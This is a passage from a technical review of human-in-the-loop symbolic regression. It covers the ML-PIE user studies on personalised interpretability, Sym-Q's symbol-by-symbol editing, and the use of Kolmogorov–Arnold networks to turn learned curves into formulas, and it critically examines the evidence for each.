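Virgolin and colleagues tested ML-PIE on two data sets with 61 engineering students in Trieste and Gothenburg. One data set relates house values in Boston to 13 properties of each area, and the other has 20 inputs for classifying 1,000 applicants for credit in Germany. The students completed 49 runs on the first and 45 on the second, and gave at least 100 answers in about half of the runs. The network rarely mispredicted an answer.

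After each run, the student saw pairs of formulas with nearly equal accuracy, one from the student's own run and one from an earlier run that used φ or formula size to measure interpretability. The students did not know which was which. Virgolin and colleagues took the personalised formulas from two points on the front, the 50th percentile of estimated interpretability and the 30th, where formulas are more complex.

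| Data set | Alternative | 30th percentile (more complex) | 50th percentile (simpler) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | φ | almost 15% in favour of ML-PIE | little difference |
| Boston | size | 20% in favour of ML-PIE | little difference |
| German | φ | 10% in favour of ML-PIE | little difference |
| German | size | about 7% in favour of size | little difference |

A plausible explanation for the exception is that even the more complex formulas on the German data were sums and differences such as x2 + x2 + x8 + x0 − x1, with no logarithms or maxima. When formulas differ only in length, counting nodes captures most of what a reader could object to. The Boston formulas were more varied, so the students' answers could add more information beyond the node count.

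Virgolin and colleagues call the preference marginal, and the sample is small. If the 20% lead on Boston means a 60 to 40 split and each run supplied one choice, the count was about 29 to 20. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in four.

The comparison also does not isolate the effect of personalisation. Unlike φ, ML-PIE learns from the individual user, but it also uses two more features and learns from preferences instead of test questions. A fairer test would have shown each student a formula from another student's run. If students liked those formulas as much as their own, one score learned from everyone's clicks would have been enough.

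Most importantly, the students only said which formula seemed more interpretable to them. They did not calculate a formula's output or explain its meaning, and they could hardly have explained it, because the researchers had not told them what the variables stood for. The earlier survey was stricter in this respect because its questions had right answers.

### What the scores cost and what they miss

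The personalised score made little difference to accuracy at the accurate end of the front and more towards the simple end. These are the average errors on the Boston test data, where lower is better:

| Measure of interpretability | Most accurate formula | 10th percentile | 30th percentile | 50th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML-PIE | 22.43 | 23.19 | 24.65 | 28.93 |
| φ | 22.62 | 21.92 | 22.44 | 24.98 |
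| Size | 22.39 | 22.68 | 23.08 | 24.24 |

At the 50th percentile, ML-PIE's error is 16% higher than with φ and 19% higher than with size. On the German data, test errors never differed by more than about one percentage point. Virgolin and colleagues suspect that the search is less efficient because the score has a random element and changes during the run, and they suggest running the search for longer. Part of the gap may also arise because each measure ranks formulas differently, so formulas at the same percentile on different fronts may not be equally simple.

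Some of the formulas on the fronts show how little the six features can register. One Boston formula in the most interpretable tenth is

(x12/−2.75) × −0.25

which is just x12/11. Anyone who had to use it would merge the two constants. ML-PIE leaves such formulas alone because simplifying every candidate would take too long, and simplifying only those on display would make the user judge something other than what the network receives.

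The printed formulas also omit the slope and intercept that the search fits around each formula before computing its error. One example, 3.0 − x4, has a mean squared error of 72 on house values that average about 22 (in thousands of dollars). Since ML-PIE standardises x4 to average zero, the formula could reach that error only after rescaling. A reader who used the printed version to predict a house price would be far off.

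### How much users disagree

A personal score is worth its cost only if people differ. To find out, Virgolin and colleagues took all the formulas on all the students' fronts, about 9,000, and had each student's network rank them. They compared the rankings with a measure called the Spearman footrule. For an even number r of formulas it is

(3/r²) · Σ |rank in one list − rank in the other|

The footrule is 0 for identical rankings, averages 1 for unrelated ones and is 1.5 for reversed ones. With four formulas, swapping the top two moves each by one place, so the footrule is 3/16 × 2 = 0.375.

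The students mostly agreed, and their networks were closer to each other than to either standard measure. Two students' networks differed by about 0.13 on average, while a student's network differed by about 0.20 from φ and about 0.25 from a ranking by size. Some pairs of students disagreed far more than the average, which Virgolin and colleagues take as a reason for personal scores.

The averages support a shared measure of readability at least as well as a separate one for each user, but they are hard to interpret. All the networks used the same six features and learned from φ before they received any clicks, which would make them agree even if the students did not. But the networks also contain a random element and learned from different pairs, so they would differ somewhat even if the students had identical tastes. No student repeated a run on the same data, which would have shown how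 large this second effect is. The students were also all engineers or future engineers, and a group that included doctors or credit officers might well disagree more.

### The second study and its negative result

Three years later, an overlapping team set out to make ML-PIE work for models other than formulas. In *An Analysis of the Ingredients for Learning Interpretable Symbolic Regression Models* (2024), Nadizar, Rovito and colleagues replaced the six features with general descriptions of an expression tree. The smallest description contains the number of times each operation and each variable occurs, the number of constants, and three numbers about the tree's shape. With seven operations and the 13 Boston variables, the network receives 24 inputs. A description that counts separately at each level of the tree needs 87, and one that records the exact position of every node needs 315.

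They first tried these descriptions on simulated users, each of which followed a fixed rule:

- Two rules were simply size and φ.
- One gave every operation, variable and constant its own random penalty and added them up.
- Two more elaborate rules let the penalty depend on the level in the tree, or on the exact position.

The network received up to 150 answers and then ranked 300 new formulas. It generally did best with the smallest description, though not by a statistically significant margin. With that description, it could not fully learn the rule that depends on exact position. It could do better on that rule with the largest description, but only with more answers than a person is likely to give.

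Two of the original design choices looked less useful than before. The warm-up helped at the start, but a network without it caught up after 20 to 25 answers. Showing the most uncertain formulas was usually no better than showing random ones, and did better only after 200 to 400 answers. Showing uncertain formulas had worked better in the 2021 test, but that network had only six inputs.

Nadizar and colleagues then ran the complete search with simulated users who answered every five seconds, or slowly in one half of the run and quickly in the other. The timing did not significantly affect the quality of the fronts. Using a fully trained network from the start did no better than using one that was still learning. This suggests that a score can change during a search without making the results worse. However, the simulations did not include a user who loses interest. Answering every five seconds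 for ten minutes produces about 120 answers, and the uneven schedules produced at least as many.

The real users were forty-two students in Trieste, who received no payment or other reward. They worked on the Boston data and on a data set about the heating needs of buildings. They barely reached 50 answers per run, and the network often predicted their answers wrongly. In a blind comparison of formulas with similar accuracy, they could choose either formula or call them equal. On average, they preferred the formulas from searches that used φ or size to those from their own runs.

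### Why the results differ

Nadizar and colleagues suggest three reasons for the negative result: there were too few answers, the description of each formula was too large, and the users were not experts in the subject.

The number of answers is the best-supported explanation. The students in 2021 gave about 100 per run, twice as many as those in 2024. In the simulations, networks trained on fewer than 50 answers could not rank formulas well. Within the 2024 study, students who gave many answers tended to prefer their own formulas. This last pattern is weaker evidence than it looks, because these students chose to answer more and may have been easier to learn from if they were more interested in formulas or more decided in their tastes.

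The change of description probably made matters worse. Nadizar and colleagues put the original number of features at four, but the 2021 paper lists six. Either way, 24 inputs for Boston and 19 for heating are several times as many, and the network has to find out from clicks which of them matter. The new inputs also leave out something that the old ones contained. Take these two formulas:

ln(x1³ + x2) and ln((x1 + x2)³)

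Both formulas have one logarithm, one cube, one addition and the same two variables. Their trees have the same depth, maximum width and share of leaves, so the 24 inputs are identical and the new network has to give both formulas the same score, however many answers it is trained on. In the second formula, the logarithm applies directly to the cube, which makes a chain of two. φ scores the formulas 4.5 points apart because of this chain, the feature it weights most heavily.

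Neither study included domain experts, so their absence cannot explain why the results differed, but it may explain why the benefit was small even in 2021. A credit officer, for example, might prefer a longer formula because it shows the applicant's income and debt as a ratio, and neither description of a formula could represent that reason. Domain experts did judge interpretability in *SRBench++* (2025), a comparison of 12 symbolic regression algorithms, but as part of a benchmark, not to guide a search.

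The later study also differed in using random pairs, a shorter warm-up, a different network, shallower trees and one different data set. It took its formulas from the 5th and 25th percentiles, nearer the accurate end of the front. A modest experiment that tested each description with both 50 and 100 answers would distinguish between the main explanations. No such experiment, and no replication of either user study, seems to have appeared since 2024. The evidence so far is one small study that found a slight preference for personalised formulas and a later one that found the opposite.

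### How many answers are enough

In *Preference Elicitation for Step-Wise Explanations in Logic Puzzles* (2026), Foschini, Defresne and colleagues studied people's preferences among explanations rather than learned models. They showed 30 people pairs of explanations for a step in a Sudoku. One explanation might cite eight filled cells and a single rule, and the other four cells and three rules. From the choices, the program learned how heavily each person weighed the various kinds of cells and rules. The participants then compared the shortest available explanations with ones chosen using their personal weights.

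| Comparisons used for learning | Preferred the personalised explanation | Preferred the shortest | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.2% | 52.2% | 22.6% |
| 30 | 70.7% | 10.8% | 18.5% |
| 50 | 72.6% | 13.2% | 14.3% |

With ten comparisons, personalisation gave worse results than the standard measure. With 30 it was clearly better, and another 20 added almost nothing. This supports the view that a poorly trained personal score is worse than none, which the 2024 students' choices also suggest. Thirty comparisons may not be enough for ML-PIE, however, because it has to train a whole network, whereas Foschini and colleagues learned one weight per feature.

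The method of learning mattered as much as the number of answers. The same participants also trained an older algorithm, whose explanations led the shortest ones by 44.8% to 33.2% after 30 comparisons but trailed them slightly after 50, by 38.8% to 42.5%. Foschini and colleagues think the older algorithm relied too much on what it had already learned and so fitted a narrow set of examples too closely.

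Estimates of how many comparisons are needed tend to be lower with simulated users. *Aligning Agent Policies with Preferences* (Milani, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to decision trees that control an agent, such as a cart balancing a pole or a car avoiding potholes. Their system, PASTEL, alternates between asking which of two trees the user prefers and evolving new trees to suit the answers. It needed 20 comparisons for the cart and 40 for the car to find trees that scored about 0.98 on a scale where 1 is the best practically achievable match with the user's preferences.

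However, the simulated user's preference was a weighted sum of four features, including reward and depth, and PASTEL learned a weighted sum of the same four. A real person may care about something other than these features. Nadizar and colleagues' simulations had also looked encouraging before students took part.

PASTEL has an advantage over ML-PIE because it represents a user's taste as four weights that the user can read. A user can see, for example, that the program has given more weight to depth than to reward. Milani and colleagues present this as a benefit for users, but they did not test it with any.

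Their simulations also compared asking questions during the search with asking them all beforehand. For the car, asking them all before evolving new trees reduced the match from 0.98 to 0.72, because the program had asked about poor trees. For the cart, where the initial trees were already good, the timing made no difference. ML-PIE asks during the search for the same reason, since a user's opinion of random formulas may not help much with the ones the search finds.

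### Getting more from each answer

If people tire after 50 clicks, the program should learn as much as possible from each one. It would learn little from a comparison of formulas A and B above. B is smaller than A on five of the six features and equal on the sixth, so almost anyone would pick it, whether or not they mind a logarithm more than an extra variable. A pair is informative when each formula has some advantage over the other.

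Both later systems enforce this. Milani and colleagues remove every tree that another tree equals or beats on all features, which improved the match slightly. Foschini and colleagues require the second explanation to be better than the first on at least one feature. In their simulations, this requirement improved the result in seven of eight set-ups. Combined with rescaling the features and favouring unexplored differences, it cut the average shortfall from the best explanation by about 80%.

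Crochepierre, Boudjeloud-Assala and Barbesant, in *Interactive Reinforcement Learning for Symbolic Regression from Multi-Format Human-Preference Feedbacks* (2022), describe a web platform that lets people give feedback in three different ways. Its learner is a neural network that builds formulas by choosing rules from a grammar and receives a reward of 1/(1 + mean squared error) for each finished formula. At intervals set by the user, the platform displays the best formulas from the latest batch.

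The user can sort formulas into "Best", "Average" and "Bad". The platform then treats every formula in a higher category as preferred to every formula in a lower one. If a user puts three formulas in the top category, four in the middle and three at the bottom, the platform gets 3×4 + 3×3 + 4×3 = 33 pairs. Many of these pairs contain overlapping information, so they are less informative than 33 separate answers, but sorting ten formulas takes much less time.

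Sorting cannot express a preference between two formulas in the same category. To express one, the user can compare pairs of formulas and choose one, the other, both or neither. In the third method, the user selects a formula from the batch and builds a better one with the rules of the grammar, which the platform records as preferred to the original. This can move the search out of a region where all the candidates look alike, but the user must know how grammars work.

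The learner adjusts its probabilities directly from the resulting pairs, making formulas like the preferred ones more likely and formulas like the rejected ones less likely. ML-PIE treats accuracy and readability as separate objectives, but these comparisons mix them. The tab for comparing pairs shows each formula with a plot of its predictions against the data and a table of its scores, so a user may prefer a formula because it is clear, fits well or agrees with a known law. Mixing these reasons may be an advantage for an engineer who wants one useful formula, but it is a drawback for learning what the engineer finds readable, because the program cannot distinguish between them.

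Crochepierre and colleagues propose using the platform to recover a benchmark formula known to the researchers but not to the user, and to find a simplified relationship for a power line in simulated grid data. They report no user study, so their paper offers no evidence on which of the three ways of answering works best or whether any of them leads to formulas that people find easier to read.

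## Editing a formula while the learner is building it

When a user clicks on the clearer of two formulas, the learner gets a preference but no information about what is wrong with the other formula. A physicist who sees that a formula lacks a decaying term would rather add the term directly.

Kim, Kim and Petersen (2020), in *An Interactive Visualization Platform for Deep Symbolic Regression*, presented an early interface that lets users intervene while a neural network is training. The network generates formulas at random, scores their fit to the data and gradually makes the better ones more likely. Users follow the training in a web browser, where the curves of the best formulas appear over the data points and older curves fade. If the scores cluster early at a poor level, users can increase exploration without stopping the run. They can also add a promising formula to a priority queue,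 which makes similar formulas more likely, or remove one, but they cannot keep part of a formula and change the rest. Kim and colleagues presented the platform as a demonstration and did not evaluate it with users.

### One symbol at a time

*Sym-Q* (Tian, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) builds a formula one small decision at a time. The 2025 version of the paper, *Interactive Symbolic Regression through Offline Reinforcement Learning*, lets a person change the formula between decisions.

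At each step, Sym-Q takes the data and the expression tree built so far, in which some branches still end in gaps. It fills one gap with one of 30 symbols: the variables x1 and x2, an adjustable constant c, the integers from −3 to 5, and 18 operations. An operation opens new gaps for its arguments, while a variable or number ends the branch. The formula is finished when no gaps remain.

Suppose the data come from y = sin(x1) + 2·x1. In this invented example, Sym-Q first builds c·x1, and the user sees that the data points wave around the resulting straight line. The user replaces the top of the tree with a plus sign and puts a sine in the first gap. Sym-Q then carries on:

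| Chosen by | Symbol | Formula so far |
|---|---|---|
| User | + | ? + ? |
| User | sin | sin(?) + ? |
| Sym-Q | x1 | sin(x1) + ? |
| Sym-Q | × | sin(x1) + ? × ? |
| Sym-Q | c | sin(x1) + c × ? |
| Sym-Q | x1 | sin(x1) + c × x1 |

A numerical routine then fits c, which comes out at 2.

Sym-Q chooses symbols with a neural network in three parts. One part condenses the data points into a list of numbers, another does the same for the partial tree, and the last combines the two lists and gives each of the 30 symbols a score Q. Tian and colleagues trained the network on five million artificial formulas, for which they knew the correct symbol at every step. Training reduces this loss:

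loss = −log( e^Q(correct symbol) / Σ e^Q(each symbol) )

Suppose there are only three symbols to choose from: a logarithm, which is correct and scores 2, a sine, which scores 1, and a plus sign, which scores 0. The fraction is then 0.67 and the loss is 0.41. If training raises the logarithm's score to 4, the fraction rises to 0.94 and the loss falls to 0.07.

The network learns to imitate correct steps. Tian and colleagues call this reinforcement learning, with the fit of the finished formula as the reward, but the reward does not appear in the loss, and they acknowledge that the objective is close to ordinary supervised learning. The 2024 version describes an optional second phase, in which the network continues to learn on a new data set and the fit of its own formulas does affect the updates.

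The network has no record of who placed a symbol, so it continues from a person's choice exactly as it would from its own. The earlier system in *Controllable Neural Symbolic Regression* (Bendinelli, Biggio and Kamienny, 2023) instead let users describe the formula they expected, for example its size, its symmetries, or parts that it should or should not contain. A separate network processed these descriptions and passed them on as an additional input. The formulas usually matched a single description well. When the descriptions covered every property, the match got worse as the system considered more candidates, probably because it favoured the descriptions that agreed best with the data. That system can depart from a description to fit the data, but a symbol that a person places in Sym-Q's tree stays there.

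### An expert who is always right

The main benchmark has 963 equations, made from about 100 skeletons with roughly ten sets of constants each. The same skeletons occur in Sym-Q's training data, so the benchmark tests whether it can recognise a familiar structure with new constants. Sym-Q recovered 42.7% of the skeletons when it always took the highest-scoring symbol, and 82.3% when it developed 128 partial formulas in parallel and returned the best-fitting result. NeSymReS, a neural network from 2021 that writes a formula from the first symbol to the last, recovered 63.4% with the same number of candidates.

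Tian and colleagues tested human input with a simulated expert. They ran n experiments for an equation that takes n steps to build. The learner started with an empty tree in the first experiment, the first correct symbol in the second, the first two in the third, and so on. Sym-Q fit the data better and recovered a larger share of skeletons as it received more symbols. NeSymReS also improved, but less steeply and less consistently.

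Some of this rise would occur even if the learner made no use of the help. For example, a learner that gets each symbol right 90% of the time, regardless of the earlier symbols, would correctly complete 0.9⁸ = 43% of eight-symbol formulas on its own. If someone supplied the first four symbols, it would correctly complete 0.9⁴ = 66%, because it would have half as many symbols to predict. Both systems received the same symbols, so the comparison with NeSymReS is more informative than the rise itself.

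In the experiment, the simulated expert always supplied symbols from the beginning of the formula, where help is least needed. Tian and colleagues checked Sym-Q's individual choices and found the most errors in the middle of a formula. They suggest that the opening steps are easier because they often consist of a plus or a multiplication sign. A person who watched the formula grow and corrected only the middle might achieve more with fewer symbols.

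The same analysis identifies mistakes a user should look out for. Sym-Q often confuses sine with cosine, tends to choose operations that were common in its training data, and often picks the wrong whole number when the formula needs a specific one. A plot may not reveal the first mistake, because sin(x + 1.571) and cos(x) are almost the same curve.

### Known equations with a missing term

The next test is closer to a scientist's work, in which a textbook formula may describe a falling object well but leave out air resistance. Tian and colleagues took physics equations with up to three variables and altered each one by adding or multiplying in another term, such as a constant, a periodic term or an exponential decay. The learner received data from the altered equation, either with no help or with the original formula as a starting point. Neither system used a wide search, so that the results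 would reflect the networks themselves.

Without help, Sym-Q and NeSymReS did about equally well. Given the textbook formula, Sym-Q recovered the exponential terms in more than 75% of the equations. For added constants and linear terms, which might represent a badly calibrated sensor, it recovered between 40% and 80%, depending on how large the term was relative to the data.

NeSymReS sometimes did worse with a correct textbook formula than without it. Tian and colleagues give two possible reasons. The first is that a complete textbook formula may look finished, so NeSymReS outputs the symbol that ends a formula instead of continuing. They tried to rule this out by forbidding that symbol as the first output and by applying the same completeness checks as for Sym-Q. The second reason, which seems likelier after these precautions, is that a textbook might write a law differently from the training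 data, for example as ½·g·t² instead of g·t·t/2. The network then has to continue from an opening unlike any it was trained on, so even correct help from a person can make its results worse.

The test leaves out a decision that a scientist would have to make. A complete textbook formula has no gap, so the scientist must attach a plus or multiplication sign to it before Sym-Q can add anything. For a falling object, this means choosing between ½·g·t² + ? and ½·g·t² × ?, and the scientist may not know which is right. The researchers knew which sign to use because they had added the missing terms themselves.

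### Finding the exoplanet formula in three attempts

The third test uses synthetic data about a hot Jupiter, a giant planet that orbits very close to its star. The output f is a factor in the planet's apparent radius as it crosses in front of the star, and the inputs π1, π2 and so on describe the planet's atmosphere. The π in the input names is only a label, but the number π = 3.14159… also occurs in the answer.

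Without help, Sym-Q first returned a formula with a mean squared error of 7.6 × 10⁻⁴ and an R² (the share of the variation that a formula accounts for) below 0.95. Tian and colleagues attribute the error to the range of the inputs, which ran from 0.01 to 1,000, while Sym-Q had trained on values between 0.1 and 10.

They then plotted f against π1, saw that f falls in inverse proportion to π1, and gave Sym-Q this partial formula:

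f = 1/(π1 + c) × ?

The error fell to 4 × 10⁻⁶, and R² was 0.974. They concluded that only π1 and π2 mattered and that the gap should contain some function g(π1, π2). To find out more about g, they plotted f·π1 against π2. It rose like a logarithm, so they extended the partial formula:

f = 1/(π1 + c) × log(π2 × ?)

This time Sym-Q found the correct skeleton, in which each c stands for a different constant:

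f = (c + log(c·√π1·π2)) / (c + π1)

Finally, the researchers supplied known astrophysical constants to the fitting routine, which produced

f = (γ + log(2·π2·√(π·π1))) / π1

where γ is Euler's constant, about 0.577. With π1 = 100 and π2 = 10, f is 0.064. Doubling π1 reduces f to 0.034, slightly more than half, because π1 also appears inside the logarithm. The inverse proportion that the researchers saw in the plot was therefore only approximate, but it was close enough to help.

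The reported errors are hard to reconcile. An error of 4 × 10⁻⁶ with an R² of 0.974 implies that f has a variance of about 1.5 × 10⁻⁴. On the same data, the first formula's error would give an R² of about −4, far worse than always predicting the average. Either the two results come from different samples, or "below 0.95" greatly understates how bad the first formula was and the hint turned a useless formula into a good one.

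By the last attempt, the people had supplied the division, the logarithm and the position of π2. The constant outside the logarithm can be absorbed into the one inside, so Sym-Q only had to fill the gap with c·√π1.

They also had to supply the final constants, because no amount of data could have identified them. For any two constants a and b,

a + log(b·√π1·π2) = log(eᵃ·b·√π1·π2)

so the data determine only the product eᵃ·b. The values in the final formula are a = 0.577 and b = 2√π = 3.545, but a = 0 and b = 6.31 would give exactly the same predictions. Euler's constant is in the formula because the researchers put it there.

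The example shows that two good hints can lead Sym-Q from a poor formula to the right one. It is weaker evidence that a scientist with a new problem would think of such hints. Physicists had published an analysis of this problem in 2022, and the researchers who chose the hints could compare each result with the known answer. Someone who didn't know the answer might have attributed the slow rise with π2 to a small power, such as π2 to the power 0.1. A template fixed before the search could also have included both hints, and Tian and colleagues did not run a template-based program for comparison.

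Their method was also closer to restarting with a longer opening than to editing. None of the three tests measured what happens when a person replaces a wrong symbol in the middle of a formula and keeps the rest, and none involved independent users. Tian and colleagues measured only recovery and fit, although they write that the collaboration makes the resulting formulas more interpretable.

### What a wrong edit can do

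Real experts make mistakes, unlike the simulated one. The eight-symbol formula from before shows roughly how much this matters. If an expert supplies the first four symbols and gets each one right 80% of the time, the whole formula is right in 0.8⁴ × 0.9⁴ = 27% of cases, compared with 43% for the learner alone. In this simple model, experts help only if they are more reliable than the learner on the symbols they supply, which again suggests that people should intervene where the learner is weak.

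A wrong symbol can also distort what follows. *EditSR* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a learner that should build (x1 + x2)·sin(x3) but writes a plus sign in place of the sine. A plus sign takes two arguments and a sine takes only one, so the learner must leave the extra gap open or fill it with something irrelevant. A person's mistake would have the same effect. Sym-Q could not undo the mistake because its 30 actions only fill gaps, so the wrong symbol would stay until a person removed it.

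In other cases the learner can compensate for the mistake, and then the error gives no warning. Suppose the researchers had misread their first plot and supplied

f = 1/(π1² + c) × ?

Despite the mistake, Sym-Q could still fit the data perfectly by setting c to zero and putting an additional π1 into the gap. But the formula would be harder to understand, because it would have π1 in the numerator and π1² in the denominator, and a reader might think the square has physical meaning.

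### Experiments with mistaken input

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested how mistaken or noisy human edits affect a formula under construction. In the closest experiment, Xiao and colleagues tested false background statements. Their system checks formulas against statements approved by experts, and they deliberately gave it false statements that *E. coli* grows best at 15°C and pH 4, when the correct values are 37°C and pH 7. The results were worse than with correct statements but comparable to those with no statements.

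They credit this to their system enforcing the statements gradually, which leaves the data some influence. In a separate experiment with correct statements, they discarded from the start every formula that failed a check. The error hardly changed within the range of the training data, but outside that range it rose from 0.16% of the variance to 30%. Rigid enforcement can therefore do harm even when the experts are right. This is a concern for Sym-Q, where a person's symbol is binding as soon as it enters the tree. But the evidence comes from a single data set, and a statement about temperature is a different kind of input from a symbol in a formula.

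An editing tool could also limit the damage from a wrong change by continuing both the edited and the unedited formula and comparing the results. Bendinelli and colleagues tested a similar approach with their 2023 system, on problems for which it had no prior information. They made 500 random guesses about parts that the formula might contain, and the system developed ten candidates from each. It got 35% of the formulas right, against 23% when it developed 5,000 candidates without any guesses. Many of the guesses must have been wrong, but each affected only its own ten candidates, and the system chose among the candidates by their fit to the data.

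Other recent systems repair formulas automatically. EditSR starts from a finished formula and repeatedly changes the part it predicts is most likely to be wrong. It can replace a symbol, delete or rewrite a branch, or expand a variable into a new branch. Li and colleagues trained it to reverse random damage to correct formulas. They report that it recovers substantially more correct structures, especially among complex formulas. It might also undo a person's mistakes, but it was trained on random errors, and an expert is more likely to insert a plausible law that does not apply. EditSR also cannot distinguish the symbols that came from a person, so it could just as easily overwrite a correct edit.

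Brugger, Pfanschilling and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting Neural-Guided Equation Discovery Based on Residuals*, describe a program called RED that tests each part of a formula against the data. If the formula is A + B, B should equal y − A in every row, and if it is A × B, B should equal y/A. RED calculates these values, uses a symbolic regression program to find a formula that produces them, and replaces B only if this lowers the error on separate validation data. It cannot do this for a part inside a sine, because many inputs have the same sine.

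Brugger and colleagues tested RED on physics equations that the original programs had failed to solve. For NeSymReS, the median error fell from 0.46 to 0.30, but the median number of operations doubled from four to eight. For PySR, the median error fell from 0.05 to 0.02 and the number of operations stayed at two. The same check could screen human edits, though no one seems to have tried it. It would catch an edit that makes the predictions worse, but not the mistaken π1², since the learner can compensate for it. It could also reject a good edit that lowers the error only after the user makes a second change.

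## Pruning a network and replacing its parts with known functions

Editing an expression tree helps only if the person can already name the missing symbol. Another approach is to fit a neural network to the data first, so that people can look at the shapes it has learned before they name any function. A program then removes the unnecessary parts of the network, and a person or a program replaces the rest with known functions.

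### A network made of curves

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *KAN*, designed a network that suits this approach, the Kolmogorov–Arnold network (KAN). In an ordinary neural network, each connection multiplies its input by a number, and each node applies a fixed function to the sum. In a KAN, each connection carries a curve that training can bend into almost any shape, and the nodes only add:

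node = φ1(x1) + φ2(x2) + …

Each φ is a function of one variable, so a person can plot and inspect it. The program stores it as a list of coefficients for a spline, which is a chain of short polynomial pieces that join smoothly. A KAN is therefore not yet a symbolic model.

The name refers to a theorem by Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold, which states that any continuous function of several variables on a bounded region can be written using only one-variable functions and addition. These one-variable functions can be too jagged to learn, so Liu and colleagues allow more layers than the theorem uses and rely on scientific functions usually being smooth.

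The main example is exp(sin(πx) + y²), which needs only three curves. One turns x into sin(πx) and another turns y into y². A node adds the results, and the third curve applies the exponential to the sum. For x = 0.5 and y = 1, the first two curves both give 1, the node gives 2, and the output is e² ≈ 7.39.

### From fifteen curves to a formula

Liu and colleagues describe how a hypothetical user, Alice, could recover this formula from data. She starts with two inputs, five middle nodes and one output, which makes 2×5 + 5×1 = 15 curves.

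1. *Training with a penalty.* The network minimises its prediction error plus λ times the sum of two quantities. One is the total size of the curves, where a curve's size is its average absolute value over the data. The other is an entropy, which is high when many curves share the total evenly. Two curves of size 1 have an entropy of 0.69, while one of size 2 and one of size 0 have an entropy of 0, although the total is the same. The entropy term therefore favours a few large curves. After training, four of the five middle nodes look useless.
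2. *Pruning.* The program deletes every middle node unless its largest incoming curve and its largest outgoing curve are both bigger than 0.01. One node and three curves remain.
3. *Naming the curves.* Alice looks at the plots, recognises a sine, a square and an exponential, and fixes them. The program fits four constants for each, in the form c·f(a·x + b) + d, because the network may have stretched or shifted the functions. It could, for example, have learned 2·sin(πx) and 2·y² and compensated by halving the input to the exponential.
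4. *Retraining.* Only the constants can still change. If the error falls to the limit of the computer's precision, Alice knows that the functions are right.
5. *Reading off the formula.* The program prints e^(1.0·y² + 1.0·sin(3.14·x)).

Alice has to recognise something only in the third step, and the software can suggest functions there. Alice also chooses the starting size and the penalty, and judges whether the final error is low enough. That judgement is easy here because the data contain no noise. With real measurements, the error would never fall to machine precision, and Alice could accept a slightly wrong function.

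Liu and colleagues argue that users have more control here than in ordinary symbolic regression, which they say shows nothing useful before it succeeds or fails. This overstates the contrast, since PySR prints its candidate formulas as it runs. A clearer advantage is that a user who cannot match a curve to a known function can leave it as a spline and still have a working model.

Programs can also do the third step without human help. *Constitutive Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks in Finite Element Model Updating* (2026), which learns formulas for the energy stored in stretched, rubber-like materials, fits every function in a fixed library to each remaining curve. The program scores each function by how well it fits, minus a penalty for complexity. It then replaces the curve with the highest-scoring function and retrains all the constants.

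### Starting from a known equation

Scientists often already have an approximate equation. *KAN 2.0* (2024) describes a compiler that turns such an equation into a network. It converts the equation to an expression tree, adds connections that pass values on unchanged to give the tree the layered structure of a KAN, and merges repeated variables. The compiler succeeded on all 120 physics equations in a benchmark.

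The compiled network has no spare parts for learning anything new, so the user adds nodes or layers. The new curves start at zero, where training cannot change them, so the program has to perturb them slightly. The user then trains the network on data, prunes it and replaces the curves with known functions, as Alice did.

*KAN 2.0* tests this on a synthetic material law. Nine numbers, F11 to F33, describe how a small piece of material stretches and shears, and the network must predict the stress. For small deformations, one component of the stress roughly follows a linear law:

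P12 = 0.42·(F12 + F21)

The data came from a nonlinear law:

P12 = 0.42·(F11·F21 + F12·F22 + F13·F23)

F11, F22 and F33 stayed within 0.2 of 1 and the other numbers within 0.2 of 0, so the linear law was a good approximation, with an error of about 0.01. After the researchers built it into a network and trained, pruned and converted the result, they obtained

P12 = 0.42·(F12 + F21) + 0.44·F13·F23 − 0.03·F21² + 0.02·F12²

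with an error of 0.007. A network that started from random curves recovered the true law, with an error of 6 × 10⁻⁹. The prior knowledge appeared to be harmful.

The researchers suggest that the linear law lies near a bad local minimum, a point where every small change makes the fit worse although a much better solution exists elsewhere. The algebra fits this explanation. The true law differs from the linear one by

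0.42·[(F11 − 1)·F21 + (F22 − 1)·F12 + F13·F23]

The three corrections are equally large on average, but the network learned only the last one. That correction uses two inputs that the linear law does not use, so the network could add it without changing its existing parts. Learning the other two would have required turning existing straight lines into products.

The researchers caution against extending the result to harder tasks, where even an approximate starting point may be valuable, or to larger networks, which may have fewer bad minima. In Schmidt and Lipson's 2009 experiments, by contrast, approximate solutions sped up a search. The researchers also recovered the exact formula for another component of the same stress despite using the linear law, but there they had also supplied the determinant of F, which measures the change in volume, and they knew the answer when they chose that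 hint.

A network can also learn how much to rely on prior knowledge. *Geometry-Aware R-Structured Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (Kucherenko and Shah, 2026) lets users specify a region, such as a rectangle, in which they expect the output to behave differently. One version adds the outputs of an ordinary KAN and two branches that use the region, each multiplied by a weight learned in training. Users can infer from small weights on those two branches that the region contributes little. This might not have helped with the material law, where the difficulty was the starting point.

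### Several functions for one curve

Naming a curve is harder than Alice's example suggests, because different functions can look alike over a limited range. Between −0.5 and 0.5, cos(x) and 1 − x²/2 differ by less than 0.003, but at x = 3 they are −0.99 and −3.5.

In a *KAN 2.0* experiment on the energy of a fast-moving particle, x^(1/2) fitted one curve slightly better than the correct function, x^(−1/2). A program that chose by fit alone would have picked x^(1/2). A physicist can reject it, because kinetic energy must grow without limit as the particle approaches the speed of light, and x^(1/2) does not allow that.

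The software saves a version of the network after every change, so a user who doesn't know which option is right can try both. For the relativistic mass formula, m = m0/√(1 − v²/c²), the researchers added v/c and γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²) to the inputs, and the network used both. Removing γ and retraining gave an error of 6.5 × 10⁻⁴. They then went back to the saved version and removed v/c instead, which gave an error of 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ and left the correct formula, m0·γ.

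Sometimes no known function is the correct replacement for a learned curve. *Optimized Architectures for Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) trained a standard KAN on sin(x + y²). It fitted the data fairly well, but none of its curves resembled a sine or a square. Adding switches that can turn off connections produced x and y² in the first layer but spread the sine over two further layers. Recovering the formula also required learning the network's depth.

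Choosing the wrong function for one curve can cause errors in others. Suppose Alice replaces sin(πx) with a polynomial that fits almost as well. If the network retrains, the exponential curve changes to compensate and may no longer look like an exponential. *In-Context Symbolic Regression for Robustness-Improved Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (Sovrano, Losavio and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as a basic weakness of replacing curves one at a time by how well each fits in isolation.

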